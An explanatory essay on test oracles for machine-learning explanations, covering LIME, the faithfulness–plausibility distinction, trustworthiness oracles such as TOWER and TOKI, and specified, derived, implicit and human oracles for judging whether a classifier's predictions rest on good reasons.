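# Test oracles for trustworthiness: deciding pass or fail from a model's explanations

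## What a test oracle is, and why a model's reasons lack one

A test oracle is a rule or procedure that decides whether a system's behaviour on a test passes or fails. The rule is easy to write for a program that squares numbers, since an input of 7 should return 49. For a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort inputs into classes, the oracle is usually a label, and the classifier passes when its answer matches the class someone has recorded as correct for that input. A label covers only the answer, and a classifier can give the right answer for reasons that stop working on new data. Some software-testing researchers have started to look for oracles that also check the reasons, by inspecting explanations of individual predictions.

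The standard example is a classifier that sorts posts from two internet discussion groups, one on Christianity and one on atheism. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined it in *Why Should I Trust You?* and found that it correctly classified 94% of posts it had not seen in training. But the words driving individual predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those come from the atheism group. The word does predict the class in that dataset, but it is a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data without being a valid reason for it.

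To test how much the shortcut hurt accuracy outside the newsgroups, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class. The classifier scored 57.3% on these pages, where chance is 50%. They also trained a second version on data from which many of the features that do not generalise had been manually removed. It did worse on the original test posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone who chose between the two by test accuracy would have picked the one that generalised worse.

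Every correct prediction of the first classifier passed its test, including those based on the header word "Posting". The label shows that "atheism" is the right class for a post, but not whether a header word is an acceptable reason for choosing it.

### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden's work in 1978. In a 1981 passage that Michael Bolton quotes on his software-testing site DevelopSense, Howden describes an oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, which could be a table, hand-calculated values, a simulation or an informal description of the design. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling acceptable from unacceptable behaviour when the expected result is unknown or impractical to obtain.

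Elaine Weyuker, in *On Testing Nontestable Programs*, pointed out that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one, which sometimes makes the problem milder. Bolton gives the example of the cosine function, whose values lie between -1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 for the cosine of 72 must be wrong. Bolton also objects to Howden's description because output is only correct relative to some theory or principle, and the oracle itself may be wrong. This worry is serious for a model's reasons, even if it seems fussy for arithmetic, because people disagree far more about what counts as a good reason than about square numbers.

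Barr and colleagues give the formal vocabulary. A test is a sequence of stimuli (whatever the tester does to the system) and responses (whatever the tester observes). An oracle $D$ is a partial function from such sequences to true or false, where "partial" means that for some sequences it may give no answer at all. Next to it they set a ground truth oracle $G$, which covers every sequence and always gives the right answer. $G$ is a device for definitions, and nobody has one except in the most trivial cases. With it they define two properties of a real oracle, for any test sequence $a$:

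$$\text{sound: } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a) \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$$

A sound oracle accepts only acceptable behaviour, and a complete oracle accepts all acceptable behaviour. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes the failures with more familiar terms from decision theory. An unsound oracle produces misses, which means it passes some unacceptable behaviour, while an incomplete one produces false alarms, which means it fails some acceptable behaviour. Completeness alone is easy to achieve, since an oracle that passes everything is complete.

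Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, use the same two properties and give everyday examples of each failure. An oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ raises a false alarm when it rejects a program that prints 1.3334, if that precision is good enough for the application. An oracle that observes only some of a program's outputs will miss any fault that appears only in the others. Staats and colleagues think such omissions are common enough that oracles are rarely sound in practice.

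The label is an oracle of this second kind. Mislabelled data aside, it checks the class about as well as any test can, but it is unsound as a check on the class and the reasons together, because it is compared only with the class.

Barr and colleagues also allow for oracles that cannot commit. A probabilistic oracle $\tilde{D}$ returns a number between 0 and 1 in place of true or false. It is probabilistically sound if

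$$P(\tilde{D}(w) = 1) > \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; G(w)$$

and probabilistically complete if the implication runs the other way. The margin $\varepsilon$ has to be large enough that the oracle clearly beats a coin flip, and then a tester can reach any level of confidence by asking repeatedly. This helps against random error in the verdict. It does not help with an oracle that gets the same case wrong every time, and an oracle that mistakes "Posting" for a religious word would presumably do exactly that.

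Barr and colleagues write in the survey that, in general, no oracle can be both sound and complete. They add that one could argue philosophically that a human oracle is both, in which case correctness becomes a subjective human assessment. Few people would accept that for a squaring program, but human assessment is close to the only standard available for deciding whether "Posting" is a good reason to call a post atheist.

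### How LIME extracts reasons from a classifier

Nobody can judge a model's reasons without first observing them, and most classifiers output only a class and some probabilities. An explainer is a method that produces an explanation of a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the explainer that recurs throughout this literature. It outputs an attribution, which scores each part of the input, here each word, for its influence on the prediction.

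LIME treats the classifier as a black box and experiments on it. Suppose the input $x$ is a post of forty words. LIME makes thousands of damaged copies of it, deleting a random selection of words from each; a string of ones and zeros, $z'$, records which words remain in a copy $z$. It runs the classifier $f$ on every copy and notes the probability $f(z)$ of the class in question. It then weights the copies by how close they are to the original, with

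$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

where $D$ is now a distance between texts (not an oracle) and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. A copy that has lost two words counts for much more than a copy that has lost thirty. Finally it fits a linear model $g$, with one coefficient per word, that makes the weighted error

$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

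as small as possible while using at most $K$ words. In practice LIME first picks the $K$ words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by ordinary least squares. The coefficients are the attribution. If the probability of "atheism" tends to drop whenever "Posting" is missing, "Posting" gets a large positive score. For images the procedure is the same, with patches of similar pixels in place of words.

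All of this is fast for small models. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. But the explanation is an approximation, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe two cases where it fails. The presence or absence of patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the sepia is everywhere. And if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will describe it.

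"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested it against known answers. The experimenters trained two kinds of simple classifier on book and DVD reviews, limiting each prediction to at most ten words that they could identify by inspecting the classifier. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. That is encouraging, but these classifiers were deliberately simple, and LIME is most needed for classifiers that can't be checked this way.

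### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers keep conflating two separate properties of an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Plausibility is how closely its reasons match what people accept as good reasons, or in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, how convincing the explanation is to humans.

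The newsgroup explanation is faithful, as far as anyone can tell, but not plausible. "Posting" is an absurd reason for filing a post under atheism, yet the classifier's collapse on web pages suggests that it did rely on words like this. For the opposite case, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a second program that learns from human-written explanations to generate a text justifying the classifier's decision. The text will probably read well because it imitates what people wrote, but nothing ties it to what the classifier computed. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation of this sort, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

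Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because someone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the explanations look better when the classifier is right, even though the highlights would not show how the classifier reached its answers.

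An oracle that checks whether a model's reasons look good tests plausibility. Faithfulness needs a separate test, and there is no settled one. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes current methods as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Their conclusions vary across tasks and models, and the thesis treats validation as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier abandoned a strict yes-or-no judgment, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and therefore loses information. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular tasks or even particular inputs, and to ask when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. A pass-or-fail oracle for reasons has to rely on these imperfect measures.

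*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also from 2020, takes a harsher view of plausibility. It defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful, and concludes that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue. This is an objection to building explainers to persuade, so it has less force against an oracle, which leaves the explainer unchanged and treats an implausible explanation as evidence against the model. But if someone tunes the explainer to make its explanations look good, bad models will pass the test too.

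### From trustworthy systems to trustworthy predictions

Testers have settled on the word "trustworthy" for systems that are right for the right reasons. They take their definition from *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021), which counts a system as trustworthy for a given stakeholder in a given context exactly when (a) it works properly in that context and (b) if the stakeholder came to believe (a), that belief would be justified.

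Trust, by contrast, is an attitude that somebody has towards a system. People can trust a system that isn't trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is. A judge may put great trust in a system for assessing defendants that is in fact racist, and an elderly driver may refuse to trust a navigation system despite knowing that it is very reliable. Because of clause (b), a system can also be trustworthy to one person and not to another. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a new cancer detector that is trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail, but not to her friend the oncologist, who has no insight into it. "Works properly" is deliberately vague. A hiring system must be fair to work properly, even if nobody wrote fairness into its requirements.

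Explanations are relevant to clause (b) because an accurate one helps a person understand the system, and that understanding can justify the belief that it works. Whether explanations also increase people's trust is a separate, empirical question. Kästner and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations had no effect on trust or reduced it. One possible reason they give is that the explanation reveals a problem, which is what a tester wants an explanation to do.

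Kästner and colleagues left open how to assess trustworthiness reliably. Two overlapping groups later addressed this question for text classifiers, each with a tool that compares the words in an explanation with the name of the class. *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024) presents TOWER. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2025) presents TOKI and gives fuller definitions.

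Tung and colleagues define an explainable prediction as a pair $p = \langle \hat{y}, e \rangle$, where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $e$ is the explanation, a list of the contributing words with their importance scores. A prediction is trustworthy if it "is correct and the reasoning behind it is also plausible". A trustworthiness oracle is a function that takes a correctly classified input and its explainable prediction, and returns true if the prediction is trustworthy and false otherwise. They base this definition on Barr and colleagues' test oracle, but include the explanation in the observed response.

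Tung and colleagues depart considerably from Kästner and colleagues' definition. They require that the stakeholder *has* a justified belief in the model, where the original required only that the belief would be justified if the stakeholder formed it. Taken literally, this means that a system that works properly is not trustworthy to someone who has yet to form any belief about it, however good the available evidence. (Cho and colleagues keep the conditional.) In practice the change hardly matters, because the definition of a trustworthy prediction leaves out the stakeholder. It requires plausible reasons but doesn't specify who has to find them plausible. For text, Tung and colleagues use semantic relatedness in place of a person's judgment. The reasoning counts as plausible if the words that contribute most are related in meaning to the class, in the loose way that "penguin" is related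 to "Antarctica".

An explainable prediction can be wrong, right because of related words, or right because of unrelated words. The oracle has to separate the last two. Tung and colleagues set wrong predictions aside because they consider the error itself more urgent to investigate. Cho and colleagues also set them aside, but they argue that a wrong prediction is untrustworthy by definition, so the label is enough to fail it and an oracle doesn't need to check the reasons.

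This filter discards some useful explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues show an image classifier that mistakes an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME's explanation highlights the fretboard. They consider that a reason to trust the classifier more, since the mistake is a sensible one. Under the later definitions, the prediction is untrustworthy and no one looks at its reasons. Filtering out wrong predictions also requires labels, so these oracles add a check to ordinary testing on labelled data, and a tester without labels could not use them as defined.

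After the filter, Cho and colleagues define their oracle by plausibility alone. It returns true "if the explanation is plausible and thus the prediction is trustworthy". This inference assumes that LIME's explanation is faithful, which they state openly and consider reasonable given how well LIME and similar methods perform. TOWER can also return "undefined" when confidence is too low for a decision, which makes it a partial function in the sense of Barr and colleagues.

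One can build an oracle for reasons without an explainer if one already knows which reasons are bad. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in a simulation. They picked 25% of a dataset's features at random, declared them untrustworthy, and labelled a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features from the input changed it. They then used these labels to grade explainers, and LIME did better than the alternatives. This gave them something like $G$, because they had decided which features were bad. Nobody has such a list for a real classifier, since anyone who had known in advance that "Posting" was a problem would have deleted it before training.

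### Why robustness tests do not settle it

Testers already change details of the input to find predictions that depend on the wrong ones. A prediction is locally robust if it stays the same under changes that would not alter a human's decision, such as swapping words for synonyms. If robustness tests caught every prediction made for bad reasons, testers would not need an oracle for reasons.

Tung and colleagues give the example of an Amazon review that a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT correctly and confidently marks as negative. According to LIME, the words that matter most to this prediction include "back", "the", "anything" and "through". They attacked the prediction with TextAttack, a standard tool for generating changes meant to flip a prediction, and then by hand, replacing ten words with synonyms, such as "back" with "end", "anything" with "whatsoever" and "slow"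 with "obtuse". The classifier still marked every version as negative, so the prediction passes this test. But when they deleted some of the words unrelated to sentiment, the classifier switched to positive, although the review still contained "too slow", "rough patch" and "give up". Inserting "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review flipped that prediction as well.

The example is good, but it does not show quite as much as the paper claims. The paper says the inserted words leave the meaning of the positive review unchanged, so that flip is itself a failure of robustness. A robustness test with the right changes would have found it, but it is hard to know which words to insert, and here they came from the explanation. It is also a little odd that the prediction did not change when the words it supposedly rested on were replaced. Perhaps the classifier responds to filler words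 generally, or perhaps LIME's list was incomplete. The deletions and insertions are the stronger evidence, because they test the classifier directly and do not require LIME to be faithful.

The two properties still differ in principle. A prediction can rest on good reasons and still be fragile, for example if the classifier handles "dreadful" correctly but fails on a rarer synonym. A prediction can also rest on a shortcut and stay stable under every change a tester tries, because the shortcut happens to be present each time. Tung and colleagues conclude that the two problems overlap but are not the same, which seems right.

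Finally, a verdict on a model's reasons applies to only one prediction. Tung and colleagues call this local trustworthiness, and define global trustworthiness as the ability to make trustworthy predictions across a broad range of inputs. They warn that a model can do well on most of the predictions examined without being trustworthy as a whole. Cho and colleagues average TOWER's verdicts over many test cases to score a model, but the score describes only those cases. The restriction comes partly from the explainer. LIME fits its linear model to the neighbourhood of a single input, and a word that decides the prediction for one post may have no effect on the prediction for the next.

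## Options borrowed from software testing

A tester needs a standard to compare an explanation with before passing or failing a prediction on its reasons. Barr and colleagues sort test oracles by where this standard comes from. A specified oracle takes it from a specification, and a derived oracle takes it from other evidence about the program, such as an earlier version. An implicit oracle relies on general knowledge that applies to nearly all programs, such as that they should not crash. If none of these is available, a person has to judge. Of the 694 publications on oracles that they counted between 1978 and 2012, 317 deal with specified oracles, 245 with derived oracles, 76 with implicit oracles, and 56 with how to manage without an automatic oracle.

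The survey does not discuss explanations, but its categories apply if one treats the explanation as part of the program's output. The newsgroup classifier, which relies on "Posting", is a useful test case, and several of these oracles would probably pass it.

### Written rules

A specification for reasons can be a single rule about which ones are off limits. Suppose a bank uses a classifier to accept or reject loan applications and does not want it to consider the applicant's sex. An explainer such as LIME gives each feature $j$ of an application a score $e_j$. Let $T_k(e)$ be the $k$ features whose scores are furthest from zero, and let $P$ be the set of prohibited features. The rule is then

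$$D(e) = \text{pass} \iff T_k(e) \cap P = \emptyset$$

Say the classifier rejects an applicant, and the scores towards rejection are 0.31 for income, 0.22 for postcode, 0.15 for existing debt, 0.09 for sex and -0.04 for years in the current job. Sex comes fourth, so the prediction passes with $k = 3$ but fails with $k = 4$, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either cut-off. Setting $k$ to 5 would fail every prediction, including those where sex has a score of 0.001. The tester could instead prohibit any score for sex above a fixed size, but would still have to choose the size.

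Barr and colleagues list translating a specification into a concrete check among the main difficulties of specified oracles, since a specification is usually more abstract than the output being tested. The bank's policy is that sex should not affect the decision at all, but the rule only checks that sex is not among the three or four largest influences.

Deleting the applicant's sex from the data creates a bigger problem. Every prediction then passes for every $k$, but the classifier may still work out the applicant's sex from a first name or a history of part-time work. The postcode, second on the list above, may stand in for ethnicity. The bank can add all of these to $P$, but only after someone suspects them. Similarly, a rule against header words would have caught "Posting" at once, but only if someone had thought to write that rule.

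In programming, such a rule is called an assertion, a condition that the program checks while it runs. Barr and colleagues trace the idea to Alan Turing, who wanted the developer to write the assertions and a separate tester to check them. When the rules are about a model's reasons, it might be better for the tester to write them as well as check them, since the developer has presumably already dealt with the shortcuts that came to mind.

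A rule can also require good reasons. For example, it can require at least one of the top three words to come from a list of religious terms. A prediction based only on "Posting", "Host" and "Re" then fails, even if nobody anticipated those words. The rule raises a false alarm when the top three words include good ones but none that are on the list.

### A formal model as the specification

A few tasks are defined well enough that a complete formal model can replace individual rules. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, used such formal models to test how language models explain the decisions of a policy, a system that picks an action in each state of an environment. Trained policies are often neural networks whose workings nobody can read, so people ask a language model to explain their decisions.

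Gross and Spieker describe each environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each state and the probability of every outcome. On a slippery grid, for example, the action "right" might lead to the intended tile with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a neighbouring one. A program known as a model checker works through all the reachable states. For every state $s$ it computes $V(s)$, the highest achievable probability of eventually reaching the goal. It also computes $Q(s,a)$, the probability of reaching the goal if the agent takes action $a$ first and acts optimally afterwards. The right answers to many questions follow from these numbers. The best actions in $s$ are those with

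$$Q(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

and $s$ is a dead end if $V(s) = 0$. To find out whether every successful route goes through $s$, the model checker turns $s$ into a trap that the agent cannot leave and checks whether the goal is still reachable from the start.

The language model receives a description of the environment and a state in words, and answers in a fixed format that a program can grade. Gross and Spieker asked up to ten kinds of question, such as which action is worst or which of two states is safer. Their seven environments were:

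- Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes
- the river crossing with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage
- a puzzle about measuring water with jugs
- a pickup-and-delivery task
- a stock-trading task
- a job-shop scheduling task
- the control of the water level behind a dam

They allowed 20 test cases for each kind of question and favoured the ones they expected to be hardest, such as pairs of states with nearly equal chances of success.

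On average, Qwen3.5, a model that reasons step by step, passed 85% of the tests and Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, while random guessing scored 51%. The much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 43%. On randomly chosen cases it scored 55%, about the same as guessing (54%), so Gross and Spieker conclude that it tends to pick wrong answers on the hard cases rather than guess at random.

The lead of the two larger models looks solid, but the small model, Gemma 3 1B, may not be worse than random guessing. In four of the seven environments, guessing scores exactly 0% or 100% on the questions about which of two states is more promising and which is safer. That would be very unlikely over 20 cases, so each of these scores probably comes from a single case. Without them, Gemma 3 1B averages about 50% and guessing about 47%. Some scores also seem to include partial credit. Gross and Spieker write that a probability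 counts as correct only if it equals the model checker's value, yet random guesses at it score between 45% and 75%.

Scores also vary widely between the seven small environments. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the river crossing, a famous puzzle it may have partly memorized, and 59% on job-shop scheduling, where guessing scored 53%. Gross and Spieker suggest that their results indicate how far to trust the same language models where no formal model exists. But this variation makes it hard to predict how well a language model would do in a new environment.

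These tests check claims about the environment. Gross and Spieker argue that explanations of a policy's decisions consist of such claims, so a language model that gets them wrong cannot explain any policy faithfully. This seems right, but a true claim about the environment may still be a false account of the decision. Suppose a policy has learned to go right in every state, and in one state right happens to be the best action. A language model that answers "because right is the safest way to the goal" passes because its claim about the grid is true, even though that is not why the policy went right. Gross and Spieker also acknowledge that a pass does not show that the language model's wording is faithful to its own computation.

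### A second model

Most tasks have no formal model, so testers have to derive a standard from something else. One option is a pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program that a different team writes independently. The tester runs both versions on the same input and reports a failure if the outputs differ. Davis and Weyuker proposed this for programs that people write to find an answer they don't already know.

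For explanations, the tester would train a second model, explain both models' predictions on the same input and compare the results. A simple version passes the prediction if the two lists of top words overlap enough:

$$\frac{|T_k(e^{(1)}) \cap T_k(e^{(2)})|}{k} \ge t$$

Comparing a model's explanations with those of a second model doesn't require anyone to write down which reasons are good or bad. But the newsgroup classifier would probably pass, because a second model trained on the same posts is likely to learn to rely on "Posting" too.

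*A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) uses the term "correlated failure" for cases where both versions have a fault that produces the same wrong output, so comparing them does not reveal it. The study collects advice to use independent teams and vary the algorithms, platforms and programming languages, although independent teams sometimes make the same mistakes. For trained models, this advice leaves out the most important common cause, the training data. A decision tree and a neural network trained on the same posts can learn the same shortcut.

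Comparing models trained on different data would help more. A newsgroup classifier trained on cleaned data should disagree with the original wherever a removed word decided the prediction, but Ribeiro and colleagues could build one only because they already knew what to remove. A model trained on their web pages might have exposed the shortcut even if no one suspected it, because web pages do not have newsgroup headers.

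When two models disagree, the tester still does not know which one is wrong. Patel and Hierons describe voting among several versions, but the correct ones can be outvoted. In machine learning, the label may also be wrong. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) describes CRADLE, a tool that compares predictions across different deep-learning software. A discrepancy may come from a bug in the software or from an inconsistent label, and a person has to find out which. *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* (Liem and Panichella, 2020) instead uses well-known image classifiers to look for problems in the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One label Seca mentions is "velvet", a material, which does not stand out in a picture the way an object does.

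Two correct squaring programs must always agree, but two sentiment classifiers can both be right about a review and still have different explanations, with one relying on "dreadful" and the other on "refund". The overlap rule would raise a false alarm here, and lowering $t$ to avoid it would let more shortcuts pass.

### An earlier version of the same model

Regression testing uses the previous version of a program as the standard for the new one. Patel and Hierons note that this is widespread in practice because the version to compare against already exists. To test explanations this way, the tester would store the explanations for a fixed set of inputs, retrain the model, and fail any prediction whose top words have changed too much.

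The tester has to decide how large a difference between explanations should fail the test. LIME deletes words at random, so even two explanations of the same prediction can differ. The tester can explain the old model twice and use the difference as a baseline. Seca describes a similar idea from Murphy and colleagues, who use a function to decide whether two outputs are close enough to count as equal.

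A regression oracle is useful for catching new faults. If new training data introduces a shortcut, the top words in the explanation change and the test fails. However, any faults in the reference model become part of the standard. If the original newsgroup classifier is the reference, a retrained model that still relies on "Posting" passes, while the cleaned model fails even though it did better on the web pages.

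Barr and colleagues have a formula for updates that deliberately change what the program should do. The tester writes a new oracle $\Delta D$ for the affected inputs and keeps the old one for the rest:

$$D_{i+1}(a) = \begin{cases} \Delta D(a) & \text{if } a \in \text{dom}(\Delta D) \\ D_i(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Developers of an ordinary program usually have some idea which inputs a change affects. Retraining a model can change its behaviour on any input, so it is much harder to predict which stored explanations will be out of date.

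### A profile of normal explanations

Testers can also learn what explanations usually look like and flag any that depart from the pattern. The tool Daikon does something similar for ordinary programs. It records conditions that held every time a program ran on a set of inputs, such as a variable never being negative. Testers can then check whether those conditions hold in later runs. Many of them are accidents of the inputs used and may not hold for others. In one study that Barr and colleagues cite, people misclassified half of the incorrect conditions.

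Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, applied the idea to attributions for a self-driving car in a simulator. The car's neural network, DAVE-2, turns camera images into steering angles. An explainer, SmoothGrad, scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the steering angle $f(x)$. Because this quantity jumps around, SmoothGrad averages it over $n$ noisy copies of the image (20 in this study):

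$$\hat{h}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. The result is a heatmap, which Stocco and colleagues call an attention map. In their example of normal driving, the heat is concentrated on the lane markings. A few seconds before the car leaves the road, much of it has moved to the background.

ThirdEye reduces each map to a single number. Stocco and colleagues tried the map's average intensity, its average change since the previous frame, and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and restore its inputs, and it does badly on inputs unlike its training data. The team fitted a probability distribution to the numbers from normal, sunny driving and set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile, so false alarms are expected about 5% of the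 time in those conditions.

Stocco and colleagues then tested ThirdEye on 349 simulated failures. About a third came from conditions that the network had not seen in training, such as snow, fog or darkness, and the rest from versions of the network with deliberate faults. ThirdEye's two best settings warned of 96% and 99% of the failures, measured up to three seconds ahead. SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that examines only the camera images, warned of 86%. But ThirdEye's precision at those settings was only about 44%, compared with 31% for SelfOracle, so more than half of its alarms were false. Stocco and colleagues give much more weight to missed failures than to false alarms, which makes sense for a car. They attribute the low precision to measuring it in abnormal conditions, although elsewhere they write that they counted false alarms in normal driving.

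This design has a basic weakness as an oracle for reasons, because a model's usual reasons can be bad ones. If a network had learned to steer by the trees along the road, its normal heatmaps would highlight trees, and the oracle might flag a heatmap that highlighted lane markings instead. Similarly, "Posting" is a normal reason for the newsgroup classifier, so the oracle would have no grounds to flag it. Average heatmap intensity is even less suitable because it ignores where in the image the heat is.

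Even for predicting failures, explanations may not be the best signal. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested other methods in the same simulator. The more successful one trains several copies of the network from different random starting points and measures how much their steering angles differ, much like running several versions of a program. They report detecting 6–15% more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye. Two of the three had worked on ThirdEye, but they now describe its scores as only a proxy for uncertainty and its heatmaps as needing a lot of computation on the road. Other monitors also work without heatmaps. *MarMot* (2023) checks metamorphic relations between several runs, and *EvoEye* (2026) predicts collisions from signals across the modules of a complete driving system.

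Measuring uncertainty does not replace checking a model's reasons. A network can be very confident in a prediction that rests on a shortcut, and if all copies of the network have learned the same shortcut, their predictions will agree.

### Implicit checks

Implicit oracles flag behavior such as crashes and memory leaks, which are nearly always errors, whatever the program is for. The equivalent for explanations would be to flag any that are empty, consist entirely of function words such as "the" and "of", or contradict the output. An attribution contradicts the output if, for example, all of its top words count against the predicted class. A written explanation does so if it argues for a different answer from the one the model gave. These checks need no labels and almost no knowledge of the task, so a tester can run them on any input, just as software testers feed a program random inputs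 and wait for a crash.

The checks are easy to run but detect few problems. The Amazon review from Tung and colleagues, whose top words include "back", "the", "anything" and "through", might fail the function-word check, depending on whether the tester's list includes "back" and "anything". The newsgroup posts would pass because "Posting" and "Host" are ordinary content words.

Implicit oracles can also produce false alarms. Barr and colleagues warn that these oracles are not universal, and that even a crash can be desirable in a system meant to find crashes. Function words are legitimate evidence for a classifier that identifies authors by their style, and "not", which often counts as a function word, can determine the sentiment of a review. An empty explanation may also result from a problem with the explainer. LIME might give every patch a score near zero for the sepia-based "retro" classifier,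 even though the classifier works as intended.

### People as the last resort

If no automatic oracle is good enough, a person has to read the explanations. Barr and colleagues call this effort the human oracle cost and divide it into writing oracles and evaluating test results. If a judge needs 30 seconds to read a post, look at its top words and decide, a thousand predictions take more than eight hours. Having three people judge each prediction takes 25 hours of work in total.

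Retraining makes this worse. Testers can reuse an input's label for every later version of the model, but a judgment about reasons covers only one explanation of one prediction and may no longer apply once the model has changed. Judgments about single words last longer. If a judge rejects "Posting" as a reason for predicting atheism, the tester can add it to the list of prohibited words and check later explanations against that list without asking the judge again.

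Barr and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the effort of human judging. Testers can give people fewer and shorter cases, or make each case easier to judge. In one project they cite, people judged test inputs faster and more accurately when the inputs were readable strings. Others have paid strangers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to do the judging, which proved feasible only when the problem was presented clearly and there was enough documentation to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Most people could judge a model's reasons for classifying a film review as positive or negative with very little documentation, but judging its reasons for a medical diagnosis would require a specialist, whose time costs far more.

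The options differ mainly in what the tester has to supply and in which faults get through:

| Oracle | Compares the explanation with | The tester must supply | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified: written rule | Prohibited or required reasons | The list and a cut-off | Prohibited lists miss shortcuts that nobody thought of |
| Specified: formal model | Exact facts about the environment | A complete model of the environment | True claims that were not the actual reasons |
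| Derived: second model | Another model's explanation for the same input | A second model, preferably with different training data | Shortcuts that both models learned |
| Derived: earlier version | The explanation from before retraining | Stored explanations and a tolerance | Faults that the old version already had |
| Derived: profile of normal | The usual pattern of explanations | Many normal runs and a threshold | Bad reasons that are common |
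| Implicit | What holds for almost any explanation | A few simple checks | Bad reasons in a well-formed explanation |
| Human | The judge's own idea of a good reason | Paid time, often again after retraining | Bad reasons that sound convincing |

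## Plausibility judged by people

Most people will immediately object to an explanation that gives "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as the reasons for classifying a post under atheism, but a tester needs a rule for turning that objection into a fail. Researchers have asked people for the verdict directly, inferred it from what people guess, calculated it from scores on several criteria, or compared the explanation with words that annotators had already marked. The choice of rule also affects what anyone can conclude about automatic oracles such as TOWER and TOKI, because their developers evaluate them against these human verdicts.

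### Asking for the verdict

Cho and colleagues asked for the verdict directly when they built the labelled set for TOWER. They used eight classifiers, each tuned on a different public dataset of news articles, reviews, tweets or similar texts, and three of them did the labelling themselves. Each prediction went through the same steps:

1. The labeller reads the text and the list of possible classes, then guesses the class.
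2. The labeller sees LIME's top ten words, with their importance scores, and the same words highlighted in the text.
3. The labeller calls the explanation trustworthy, untrustworthy or undefined.
4. A second labeller does the same. If the two disagree, a third joins them, and if all three differ the team drops the prediction.

The team also drops the prediction if a labeller guesses the wrong class, but the labeller does not find out.

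Labellers guess the text's class before judging the word list so that they have to read the text. Otherwise, someone could approve the list for a negative film review because "dreadful" is at the top, even if the reviewer had used the word about a different film. A correct guess also suggests that the labeller understood the text well enough to judge reasons for its class.

Cho and colleagues started with 501 predictions and kept 328. They dropped 139 because of a wrong guess, 15 because no two labellers agreed, and 19 by mistake. Of the 328, they labelled 293 (89%) trustworthy, 21 (6%) untrustworthy and 14 (4%) undefined.

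The 139 wrong guesses are a problem because they make up 28% of the sample, number more than six times the untrustworthy predictions in the final set, and probably differ from the predictions that remained. TOWER is meant only for correct predictions, so these should be texts where the classifier chose the recorded class and a careful reader did not. Sometimes the recorded class will be debatable, as when a question on Yahoo Answers fits two topics. But a classifier that outdoes a person on an unclear text may well be using a shortcut, and the filter removes such cases before their explanations can count. The untrustworthy share would be 34% if all 139 were untrustworthy and under 5% if none were.

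The filter is also stricter for some datasets than for others. A labeller who guesses at random passes it half the time when there are two classes, but only one time in twenty for 20 Newsgroups, which has twenty classes. From 20 Newsgroups, 26 predictions passed, compared with 51 from each of two review datasets with two classes. Of the 21 untrustworthy predictions, 14 came from the three datasets of positive and negative reviews.

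The labellers disagreed on more than the 15 predictions dropped for disagreement. With three possible labels, a prediction was dropped only if each labeller chose a different one. If the third labeller agreed with either of the first two, the prediction stayed in the set with a single label.

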